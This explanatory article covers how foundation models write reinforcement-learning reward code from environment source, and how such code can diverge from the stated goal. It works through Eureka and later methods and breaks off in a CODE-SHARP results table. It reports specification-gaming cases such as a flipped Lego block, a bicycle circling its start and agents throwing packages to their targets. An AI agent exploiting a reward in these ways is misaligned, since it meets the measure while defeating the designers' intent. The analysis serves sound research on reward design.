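# Reward functions written by foundation models from environment source code, and whether they match the stated goal

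## What would it mean for reward code to match a stated goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and driving controllers, usually in a simulator. The reward function is the code that turns events in the simulator into the reward. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of the researchers and practitioners reported writing this code by manual trial and error. Since 2023 researchers have been giving the job to foundation models, large pretrained models that take in and produce text or code. They give the model a sentence describing the task and the environment source code, which defines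 what the agent can observe and do and how the simulated world responds. The model then writes the reward code.

Reward code can run without errors and train an agent to a high score while rewarding something other than the stated goal. Whether it matches the goal involves several questions, and the code can do well on one and badly on another.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot arm would include its joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ (possibly with some randomness), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones counting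 for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps in the future counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1, rewards are not discounted, and their sum stays finite only if every run eventually ends. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and in practice it is usually a neural network. Training searches for an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected return.

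Rewards are broadly either sparse or dense. In one task from ManiSkill, a set of simulated tabletop jobs for robot arms, the robot must "pick up the charger and insert it into the receptacle". A sparse reward is 1 when the charger is in and 0 at all other times. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the charger, grasping it firmly, and lining up the plug with the socket. Sparse rewards are easy to write and understand but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moving at random will almost never plug in the charger. Until it does, every attempt gets a reward of 0, however close it came.

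### The reward design problem

In the formal version of the reward designer's task, which goes back to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues around 2010, the designer chooses, among all the reward functions one could write, the one whose trained policy scores best on a separate measure of behaviour. The reward need not resemble that measure, because it is only a means of producing policies that score well on it. This is less direct than the natural description of the task, which is to write down what you want.

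Ma and colleagues adapted this for Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes and revises reward code. Given a string l that describes the task, the model must output code R that maximises F(A(R)). Here A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F is a fitness function, or task metric, that the benchmark supplies. The string l is an input to the model but does not appear in F(A(R)). If F doesn't measure half of what l describes, reward code that omits that half can still get a perfect score.

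A later paper, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), closes this gap in theory. It defines the best reward R as the one that maximises S(L(E, R), I), where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, I the instruction, and S a judge that compares the trained policy's behaviour with the instruction itself. But somebody has to build S, and a judge that can compare a video of a robot with an English sentence is much less reliable than a distance threshold.

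Reports of results often conflate the stated goal, the task metric and the intended goal. In the charger task, the stated goal is the sentence about picking up the charger and inserting it. The task metric is a few lines of code that return true when the charger is within 5 millimetres of its target position and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target orientation. The intended goal is what the person who wrote the sentence wants, which presumably includes unbent prongs and an arm that does not slam into the table, though neither the sentence nor the code mentions these. The metric also omits part of the stated goal, since it does not check that the gripper ever held the charger.

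### Three kinds of match

Semantic faithfulness is the degree to which reward code rewards what its description says and nothing else. The narrowest question is whether the success test, the code that returns true or false depending on whether the goal has been reached, is true in exactly the states the description picks out. A test can be too generous (a false positive, where the agent gets the reward without meeting the goal) or too strict (a false negative, where the agent meets the goal and gets no reward). *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example of a generous test. The designers of a block-stacking experiment wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. Krakovna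 and colleagues point out that a better test would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block.

A reward function can also match a goal in a broader sense, by ranking behaviour as a person with the goal would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call this reward alignment. Any reward function, taken with a discount factor, ranks trajectories by their return, or by expected return where chance is involved. In the paper's example, a car that drives safely gets a return of 10, one that stays parked gets 0, and one that crashes gets −50, which is the order most people would give.

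The same numbers also determine how risky choices are ranked, and those rankings look worse. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked, though few passengers would accept that risk. A driver who crashes with probability p has an expected return of 10 − 60p, so this reward favors driving over staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. To make staying parked preferable to driving with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10,000. A reward can therefore put all three outcomes in the right order and still rank risky choices badly, because expected return depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

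A success test is even worse as a ranking. It would score the three trips 1, 0 and 0, so a parked car would tie with a wreck, and any chance of arriving, however dangerous, would rank above no chance. The test may be true in exactly the right states and still have this problem, because a yes-or-no answer can't rank one successful run above another, or one failed run above another.

The last question, and the one most people care about, is whether an agent trained on the reward does what it was told. Instruction alignment is the degree to which the agent's behaviour follows the whole instruction, including the manner the instruction asks for. Lee and colleagues measure it separately from success, which is useful because humanoid robots instructed to push a package to a target sometimes kicked or threw it there instead.

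### How they come apart

A faithful success test does not necessarily settle the other two questions. As a baseline on twelve ManiSkill tasks, Lee and colleagues used each benchmark's own success test, unaltered, as a sparse reward, so no failure could come from a mismatch between the reward and the measure of success. After 50 million simulator steps per task, the resulting policies succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Dense rewards written by hand by the benchmark's developers reached 74% with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training.

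The failure depends on the learner, because it happens when the learner cannot find the reward. More generally, Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently under another algorithm, or even under the same algorithm with other settings. A claim that some reward code "works" is therefore a claim about the code together with a particular training procedure.

Reward code can also test the end state accurately without testing how the agent reached it. If the code checks only where the package ends up, an agent that throws the package there passes. A check on how the package is delivered can be added if somebody thinks of it and the simulator exposes the necessary variables, such as contact between the hands and the box.

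Less attention goes to the opposite case, in which an agent behaves well under a flawed reward because the learning algorithm was too weak to find the flaw. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may discover an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have settled for something closer to it. Good behaviour after training is therefore stronger evidence about that agent than about the reward. Someone who reuses the same code with a stronger algorithm, or ten times the training, can't assume the new agent will also behave well. Muslimani and colleagues raise a related worry that designers who judge a reward by watching trained agents, and repeatedly adjust it until one algorithm behaves well in one environment, can end up with a reward fitted to that algorithm and environment.

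Reward code of the usual kind also cannot express every task. The reward hypothesis, a textbook principle, holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested how far this holds for a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step and not on the history. They considered three things a person might mean by a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours, or an ordering of trajectories. A Markov reward can capture many tasks of each type, but they proved that it cannot capture all of them.

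*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses "always go in the same direction" as a simple example of a goal that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. Suppose that heading north for ever is optimal, and so is heading east for ever. Then north and east are both optimal actions in every state. Any policy that picks an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so an agent that zigzags between north and east scores as highly as one that keeps to a straight line. A reward can tell them apart if the state that the code sees also includes the direction of the first step. Instructions about manner or order ("keep hold of it throughout", "first the red one, then the blue") often need this sort of memory. Whether reward code can match such an instruction therefore depends on what the environment records, as well as on who or what writes the code.

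### Potential-based shaping

When rewards are too sparse for an agent to learn much from, the obvious remedy is to add rewards for progress. This practice, known as reward shaping, has long caused problems. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half. Similarly, a boat in the racing game *Coast Runners*, with a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, abandoned the race and circled through the same blocks repeatedly.

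Suppose an agent on a line starts three steps from a target, with γ = 1, and gets a reward of +1 for each step toward the target and 0 for each step away. Walking straight to the target gives a total reward of 3. Stepping forward and then back gives +1 and returns the agent to where it started, so it can repeat these two steps and collect more than 3 without reaching the target.

We can now define each state's potential, Φ(s), as minus its distance to the target, and reward the agent with the change in potential. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 gives a reward of −2 − (−3) = +1, as before. The step back gives −3 − (−2) = −1, so the total reward for the loop is now zero.

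| Route to the target from three steps away | Steps taken | +1 nearer, 0 away | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One back-and-forth loop, then straight there | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ten loops, then straight there | 23 | 13 | 3 |

Under the naive scheme, the longest route earns the most, and an agent that never arrives can earn even more. Under the potential-based scheme, every route that ends at the target earns the same 3 from shaping, so their ranking depends only on the original task reward. If that reward subtracts 1 per step, for example, the direct route is best, as it was without shaping.

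Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. To the task reward R one may add any term of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the optimal policies stay the same, whatever the function Φ and whatever the dynamics of the environment. The reason is that the added terms cancel in sequence. Along a trajectory of T steps, each state's potential comes in with a plus sign on arrival and goes out again with a minus sign on departure, and what remains is

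γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The second term depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can affect. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set Φ to zero in every terminal state; otherwise the leftover term would favour some endings over others for reasons unrelated to the task. A robot might then earn more reward by falling over close to the target than far from it. Under these conditions, shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that the same shift applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

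With discounting, a loop can earn positive shaping reward, but it doesn't increase the total. At γ = 0.9, the step from distance 3 to distance 2 earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2. The step back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7, which is discounted to −0.63 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns 0.57. But the total shaping reward from distance 3 is always 3, over an endless run or one that ends at the target. After the loop, the agent is back at distance 3 and still has that 3 to earn, but two steps later, when it is worth only 2.43. Since 0.57 + 2.43 = 3, the loop has only moved part of a fixed total earlier. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that individual steps round a cycle may earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

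Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping term of any other form may change the optimal policy in some environment unless one assumes more about the environment. Many other dense rewards still work, but whether they are safe depends on the details of the case.

The theorem is of limited help for generated reward code. It guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of R, so if R rewards the height of a block's bottom face, the incentive to flip the block remains. It doesn't guarantee fast learning, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed still varies with the choice of potential. The theorem also applies only when the shaping is added to a task reward. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs as replacements for the task reward, which do not inherit the guarantee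 unless someone proves a separate link to the original task.

Lee and colleagues print in full the first reward that GPT-5 wrote for the charger task. Whether it ranks inserting the charger above almost inserting it depends on a setting outside the reward function, in the rest of the environment's code, that determines whether the episode ends on success. At every step, the function gives up to 1.5 for holding the charger, up to 2 for having it near the socket, smaller amounts for alignment and similar terms, and a further 8 whenever the success test is true. It rewards the agent for being in a state rather than for changes in a potential. An agent that holds the charger just outside the 5-millimetre tolerance could therefore receive as much as 6.6 per step, and one that has inserted it as much as 14.8. If the episode continues after success, inserting the charger is clearly better. If the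 episode ends on success, the agent receives the 14.8 only once, while hovering at the edge of the socket could bring a total of up to about 130 at the discount factor of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues used. After further revisions of the code, their system did train agents that insert the charger.

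## How does a model turn environment source code into a reward function?

Most systems that write reward code use a version of the loop that Ma and colleagues introduced with Eureka. In Eureka, GPT-4 reads part of the environment's source code and a sentence about the task, then writes 16 reward programs. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each program that runs. The program whose agent scores highest on the task metric goes back to GPT-4 with statistics from its training run, and GPT-4 writes 16 more. After five rounds, the system returns the best program.

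### What the model reads

Eureka's main environments run in Isaac Gym, a simulator that trains agents on graphics processors. Each environment is a Python class. A script copies the code that computes the agent's observations into GPT-4's prompt and omits the rest, including any reward function the benchmark's developers wrote. This keeps the simulator's internals out of the prompt and makes it shorter, so it costs less and fits into GPT-4's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The copied code is mostly a list of variables. For a humanoid robot, these include the position, rotation and velocity of the torso, the angle and speed of each joint, and the force sensor readings.

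Cutting the source down to the observation code usually removes the rules for ending an episode, so GPT-4 cannot see whether an episode stops on success. In the charger task, that setting determined whether inserting the plug earned more than hovering beside the socket. The observation code can also contain parts of an old reward. The humanoid code still computes a variable called `potentials`, which is minus the distance to a target divided by the length of a time step, and keeps its previous value. Subtracting the old value from the new one gives the robot's speed towards the target. The task metric is also a change in distance from one step to the next, so the prompt contains a strong hint about how to score well.

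The prompt's instructions are generic, with no example rewards and no hints about the particular task. They tell GPT-4 to act as a reward engineer and write a program that returns the total reward and each of its components. They suggest passing components through an exponential to keep them in a fixed range, each with its own "temperature", a constant that sets how steeply the component changes. They allow only existing variables of the environment class as inputs, so a reward can refer only to things the simulator tracks. GPT-4 has to work out what those variables mean from their names and any comments.

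Eureka can also work from code that looks different from Isaac Gym's. Ma and colleagues tested it on a humanoid task in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, where the observations arrive as a single array of 376 numbers explained in a long comment. The humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 when trained with Eureka's reward, compared with 5.92 with the official reward.

### Sampling, training and selection

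Some of the 16 programs crash, for instance because they combine arrays of different shapes. Drawing many independent samples makes it unlikely that all of them do. If each program had an 80% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch ran.

Each working program is then used to train one agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The training settings are ones that work well with the benchmark's human-written rewards, which puts the generated programs at some disadvantage. The program whose trained agent scores highest on the task metric wins the round. Results vary between training runs, so a program can win partly by luck. The final program is used in five new runs, and the reported result is the average of each run's best score across ten checkpoints.

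The next prompt to GPT-4 contains the winning reward function and what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, a text summary of how each reward component, the task metric and the episode length changed during training. It also includes general advice to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero and to shrink any component that is much larger than the others. If a component hardly changes during training, the agent is not managing to improve it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. The prompt keeps only the latest winner and its statistics, so by the fourth round it no longer includes the reward functions from the second.

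In one humanoid run, GPT-4 used the training statistics to rebalance a reward for running as fast as possible. The reward was eᵛ + eʰ, where v is forward speed and h is torso height. During training, the speed term climbed from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 divided v by 5 and h by 10 inside the exponentials. At a speed of 5, this reduces the speed term from 148 to 2.7, much closer to the height term, which falls to about 1.1. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energetic actions, although saving energy was not part of the stated task. The task metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

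Each search ran five rounds of 16 programs, for a total of 80. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each environment, producing up to 400 candidate rewards per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

### A reward for turning an object in the hand

One of the Isaac Gym tasks uses the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with five fingers. The task sentence is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". Ma and colleagues print a reward for it with GPT-4's edits marked. In mathematical notation, the edited version is

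R = 0.5e^(−30d) + 0.3e^(−10m) − 0.2P

where d measures how far the object is from the target orientation, m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and P is a penalty that depends on how fast the object is spinning.

| Term | Apparent purpose | Source in the task sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5e^(−30d) | Bring the object to the target orientation | "the object to a target orientation" |
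| 0.3e^(−10m) | Keep a fingertip close to the object | Loosely, "the shadow hand" |
| −0.2P | Discourage fast spinning | None |

The weights and the constants in the exponents don't come from the sentence either. They are guesses that GPT-4 revises using training statistics.

**The rotation term.** The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. If q is the object's quaternion and g the target's, the code computes

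d = |q·g − 1| / 2

where q·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum equals the cosine of half the angle between the two orientations, when the signs of the quaternions agree. A perfectly turned object therefore has d = 0 and earns the full e⁰ = 1 before weighting. At 45 degrees from the target the term is about 0.32, and at 90 degrees about 0.01, so the agent learns little from it until the object is already roughly the right way round.

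This term expresses the main part of the sentence, but it contains a mistake. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. If the simulator reports the object's orientation as −g, the object is oriented correctly, but q·g = −1, d = 1, and the term gives almost no reward. This would be a false negative in a dense reward. How much harm it does depends on how often the simulator returns opposite signs. The fix is to take the absolute value of q·g before subtracting 1, rather than afterwards as the code does. An expert-written reward that Ma and colleagues print for another task measures the angle in a way that ignores the sign.

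**The fingertip term** rewards the hand for keeping a finger near the object. This requirement isn't in the sentence, but the hand can't turn an object without touching it. This is reward shaping, since the term rewards a means to the goal. The version before the edit added the distance m, so the reward increased as the nearest fingertip moved away from the object. GPT-4 replaced m with e^(−10m), which is largest when the distance is zero.

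GPT-4 added the **spin penalty** in response to training statistics. In a round-by-round record for the same task, the first reward had only a rotation term, and the agent's best score was 9.29 successes in a row. GPT-4 commented that episode lengths varied a lot, which might mean the agent was inconsistent, and that penalising high spin speeds could make its behaviour more stable. With a penalty in the next reward program, the agent scored 10.43. Each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be chance.

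The penalty also does close to the opposite of what its name suggests. In the edited reward above, with ω as the spin speed,

P = e^(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The exponent is negative, so the penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster.

| Spin speed ω | Amount subtracted, 0.2P |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
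| 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.0001 |

The penalty P is almost zero for an object spinning at 2 and much larger for one spinning at 0.6. To discourage fast spinning, P would have to grow with speed, for example as 1 − e^(−5(ω − 0.5)). The penalty in the round-by-round record has the same flawed form as P with different constants, yet the score went up after GPT-4 added it. The loop has no step that compares a term with its name or with the task sentence, so a term that does the wrong thing stays in the reward function as long as the agents trained on it score well.

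### What Eureka's results measure

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 2023, using a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on 29 environments with ten robots. Nine environments came from Isaac Gym and twenty from Dexterity, a benchmark of tasks for a pair of Shadow Hands. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the benchmarks' expert-written ones on 83% of tasks. Their breakdown gives 24 of 29 tasks, all nine from Isaac and 15 of the 20 from Dexterity, but it includes tasks where Eureka was only on a par with the expert reward.

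The second headline figure is a mean normalised improvement of 52%. The normalised score places the result of training directly on the task metric at 0 and the result of the expert reward at 1:

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Some tasks gave very high scores, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The comparison also uses the best of hundreds of candidate rewards for Eureka, while the expert reward is the one the benchmark's developers shipped.

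In another experiment, GPT-4 received only the task metric as feedback, without the component statistics. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with many variables. Drawing 32 programs in a single round gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so revising programs helped more than drawing extra first attempts. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered scores, but the generated rewards still matched or outperformed the expert rewards on most Isaac tasks.

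All these figures measure the task metric, not how well the reward code or the trained agent fits the task sentence. The metric was also used to choose the winning program in every round. The appendix lists each task sentence beside its metric, and the two often differ widely.

| Task | What the sentence describes | When the metric counts success |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold the kettle in one hand and the bucket in the other, and pour the water | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |
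| BottleCap | Open the bottle with two hands without letting the cap fall | A distance, presumably between cap and bottle, is above 0.03 |
| SwingCup | Hold and swing a two-handled cup with both hands | The cup is within 45 degrees of a target rotation |
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | The door-handle distance is below 0.5 |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | The door-handle distance is above 0.5 |

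A dropped bottle cap would pass the BottleCap test, since it ends up well away from the bottle. If the door-handle distance is the gap between the handles of a double door, as the name suggests, both door tests check for the opposite of what their descriptions say. A program that followed those descriptions would then score worse than one that did the opposite. The error is probably in the descriptions, which come from the benchmark's own documentation, because the task names agree with the tests.

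The kettle task shows that a reward can match the success metric while both miss the goal of pouring. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the expert reward as a starting point, and a single revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Both versions reward fingers near the two handles and the spout near the bucket. Neither contains a term for tilting the kettle or for the small balls that represent water in the simulation. A success rate of 91% therefore means that the spout usually ended up close to the bucket. The agents may also have poured, but neither the reward nor the score measures pouring.

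Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task metric may not capture what a person wants, and ran a small study in which human comments replaced the automatic feedback. They also found that many of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones, but a weak correlation is little evidence of which reward is closer to the task sentence.

### Templates and fixed reward terms

A few months before Eureka, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 much less freedom. People first write a set of reward terms for each kind of robot, such as one for torso height and one for the position of a foot. Each term measures how far some quantity is from a target value, and the reward is minus the weighted sum of these errors:

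R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is an error, such as the torso's height minus the desired height. The function n converts the error to a non-negative size, and wᵢ is the term's weight. GPT-4 chooses the terms and sets their targets and weights.

The model writes the reward function in two calls. In the first, it describes the motion the user asked for by filling in a template with blanks for numbers and choices. In the second, it translates that description into code that calls the reward terms. For the instruction "Sit like a dog", an example on the project page of *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* sets two targets for the torso, presumably a height of 0.15 and a tilt of 45 degrees, and a target of 0 for each of the four feet. A reader who knows the terms can check such a reward in a few seconds.

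A planner called MuJoCo MPC then chooses the robot's actions without any training. It repeatedly simulates a short way ahead, finds actions that earn a high reward, carries out the first and plans again. The user can watch the robot almost at once and correct it in words. The system handled about 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand on an arm, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 wrote plans from ready-made robot skills. Some instructions needed interpretation. For example, when told to head towards the sun early in the morning, the robot was expected to face east.

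The template step mattered because GPT-4 left out reward terms without it. For the instruction to open a drawer, the version with only the second call often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. That reward is arguably more faithful to the instruction, but the planner could not find a way to open the drawer with it. The missing term plays the same role as the fingertip term in the hand-rotation reward.

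Fixed terms limit both the mistakes GPT-4 can make and the goals it can express. Yu and colleagues note that their design does not support rewards that change over time, and that each new type of robot needs a new template. When Ma and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for Eureka, it clearly failed on the humanoid task, where the instruction was to run as fast as possible. The available speed term rewards closeness to a target speed, so GPT-4 had to choose a number. It chose 3.6, so running faster than that lowered the reward. The normalised score was 0. Overall, the adapted method performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on tasks with many joints, even though its terms came largely from the expert rewards.

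### A class summary and human feedback

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write free-form code, as Eureka does, but gives it an expert's summary of the environment. The summary is a short set of commented Python classes that list the robot, the objects, their properties and the type of each variable. The prompt also describes useful mathematical functions and can include one worked example, which the system retrieves from a library by finding the most similar instruction. When a program crashes, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4 for repair, which reduced the share of programs with errors from 10% to nearly zero.

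A hand-written summary can explain an obscurely named variable or show that a chair is represented as a cloud of surface points with no single position. Xie and colleagues found that their adaptation of Yu and colleagues' prompt failed on objects like this because the prompt's terms describe an object by one point. But somebody has to write the summary for each environment, and that person's choices determine what the reward can refer to.

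The two systems differ most in how they revise a reward. With Text2Reward, a user watches videos of the trained agent and writes down what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the reward. It doesn't compare a batch of candidates on a task metric. In one case, the instruction was to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down, without specifying which way up. The user had to add that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". The next agent lay the right way, a correction that a metric testing only for lying down could not have prompted.

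The six walking, flipping and posing tasks had no expert rewards to compare with. The system's developers watched 100 runs of each task and judged 94% to 100% of them successful. For 17 tasks with robot arms, they used the benchmarks' success tests. On 13 of these, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than agents trained on expert rewards, in both success rate and speed of learning.

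On a task of stacking one cube on another and letting go, two rounds of human feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% for rewards that GPT-4 had written with a worked example in the prompt. Rewards written without an example improved less. In these trials, the developers acted as ordinary users and saw only the videos and learning curves.

### How later methods search

Later work mostly keeps Eureka's setting, in which there is similar environment code and a task metric to maximise, but changes the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the reward programs in a tree, so that GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini can return to earlier branches and combine good rewards from different ones. The system still aims for the highest task metric. It chooses which branch to extend using that metric, a bonus for branches it has tried less often, and the model's own estimate of how likely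 a reward is to produce an expert-level agent. This estimate counts for less as the search goes on.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward terms, then sets their weights with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning numbers when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. Before training, the system removes duplicate candidates and measures how often each term recurs across the model's samples. It then gives rare terms more tuning, and it keeps the reward function that scores best in simulation.

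They separated the two jobs because they consider language models bad at tuning numbers. When they ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V3, performance got worse during the search on 23% of Isaac tasks, and in three quarters of those cases the model had changed only the numbers. On one task, it kept alternating between the same few settings. Their system reached its best results with about half as many training runs as Eureka.

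*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) also compares text and code to flag uncertain reward terms. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to tune each term separately against its own objective. For a walking robot, the terms might cover speed, stability and smoothness. The system adds together the best-scoring version of each term and checks the total in simulation. Separate objectives can reflect more of the task description than a single score, if they are well defined. But tuning terms one at a time can miss conflicts between them, such as a speed at which the robot is no longer stable.

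Agreement between samples helps save computation, but it is weak evidence that a reward matches the stated goal. If a model misreads an instruction the same way every time, the reward terms it writes will have low measured uncertainty. Conversely, Yang and colleagues found that some of the most unusual terms, which do not appear in human-written rewards, helped agents learn.

All three methods report higher scores than Eureka, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the model. On seven Isaac tasks, with 80 programs for each method, Gao and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 1.70 for RF-Agent and 0.63 for Eureka when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewards. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00, so Eureka went from well below the expert rewards to twice their score. On all nine Isaac tasks, Yang and colleagues report 1.61 for Eureka with DeepSeek-V3, while Mo reports 2.66.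 A normalised score for Eureka is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the set of tasks.

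## How often does a generated success test check the wrong thing?

A high score on a task metric doesn't show that the reward code does what its description says. To measure how often it doesn't, someone has to write a correct test for each goal and compare the generated test with it. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) did this for success tests that a foundation model wrote in three simulated environments. They found that 9.6% of the tests were wrong in a game similar to Minecraft, and found no errors in the other two environments.

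### How CODE-SHARP creates skills

A person chooses the task in Eureka and the systems that followed it, whereas in CODE-SHARP the model also generates the skills for an agent to learn, and one agent trains on all of them. Each skill has a short description, a success test, and a list of conditions that should hold before the agent attempts it. The model writes both the description and the test, so an audit can check whether the two agree, but no person has set a goal to compare them with.

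The main experiments used Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025. The main environment, Craftax-Classic, is a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights. The model reads the game's source code, but Bornemann and colleagues first removed every reference to its 22 built-in achievements.

In each round, the model first proposes ten skills in pseudocode. Its prompt contains the source code, the existing skills with the agent's success rate on each, and earlier proposals that failed. A second prompt has the model turn each proposal into a Python program and correct any small errors it finds in the success condition. A third has it pick at most two of the ten programs, based on whether the code is correct, whether the skill is achievable for the agent, and whether the existing skills already cover it.

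The last step is a learnability filter. A copy of the agent trains briefly on the chosen skills, and a skill enters the archive only if the agent's success rate on it rises by more than five percentage points.

The filter measures success with the generated test itself, so it shows only whether the agent can learn to make the test true, even if the test checks the wrong thing. It does remove tests that are never true, because the success rate stays at zero, and tests that are already true, say, 97% of the time, because the rate can't rise by five points. But a test that is moderately too generous will pass, perhaps more easily than a correct one, because the agent has less to learn.

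### The stone pickaxe

The success test for crafting a stone pickaxe is `inventory.pickaxe >= 2`, where 1 stands for a wooden pickaxe, 2 for stone and 3 for iron. The skill also has three conditions, each with a prerequisite skill that can satisfy it.

| Condition, in order | Skill to use if the condition is false |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one piece of wood | MineWood |
| The agent has at least one stone | MineStone |
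| A crafting table is nearby | PlaceCraftingTable |

At every time step, the program goes down the list and passes the agent to the prerequisite for the first unmet condition. That prerequisite has conditions of its own, so the program repeats the check there, and continues until it reaches a skill whose conditions all hold. The agent then works on that skill, and only that skill's success test can produce a reward. In symbols, the program applies

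T(σ, s) = uᵢ if cᵢ is the first condition of skill σ that is false in state s, and σ if all its conditions hold

over and over until the answer stops changing. Here uᵢ is the prerequisite skill for condition cᵢ.

An agent that starts with nothing has no wood, so the program passes it to MineWood. That skill requires a nearby tree, so the agent first has to find one. Once it has a piece of wood, the first unmet condition is the stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires a crafting table, which requires two pieces of wood, so the agent goes back to mining wood. Making the table and the wooden pickaxe uses three pieces in total, which leaves the agent with none. The first condition for the stone pickaxe is then false again, so the program sends the agent back to a tree, a response that a fixed sequence of steps could not make.

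The reward for completing a skill is 1 divided by the agent's current success rate on it, up to a maximum of 10. If the agent completes a skill a fifth of the time, the reward is 5. The scaling applies to false positives too, so a wrong test can give a large reward if it rarely returns true.

### Results on Craftax-Classic

Bornemann and colleagues compared their system, CODE-SHARP, with two earlier methods in which a language model chooses what an agent should learn. In ELLM, the model suggests goals that suit the agent's current situation. OMNI uses a model to pick out interesting tasks, and in this comparison it represented each skill as a fixed sequence of target states. They also built CODE-FRP, a variant of CODE-SHARP in which each skill lists its whole chain of prerequisites. They measured success by the game's own achievements, so a wrong generated test could not inflate the results.

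| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | CODE-FRP | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a stone pickaxe | 99.7% | 53.2% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
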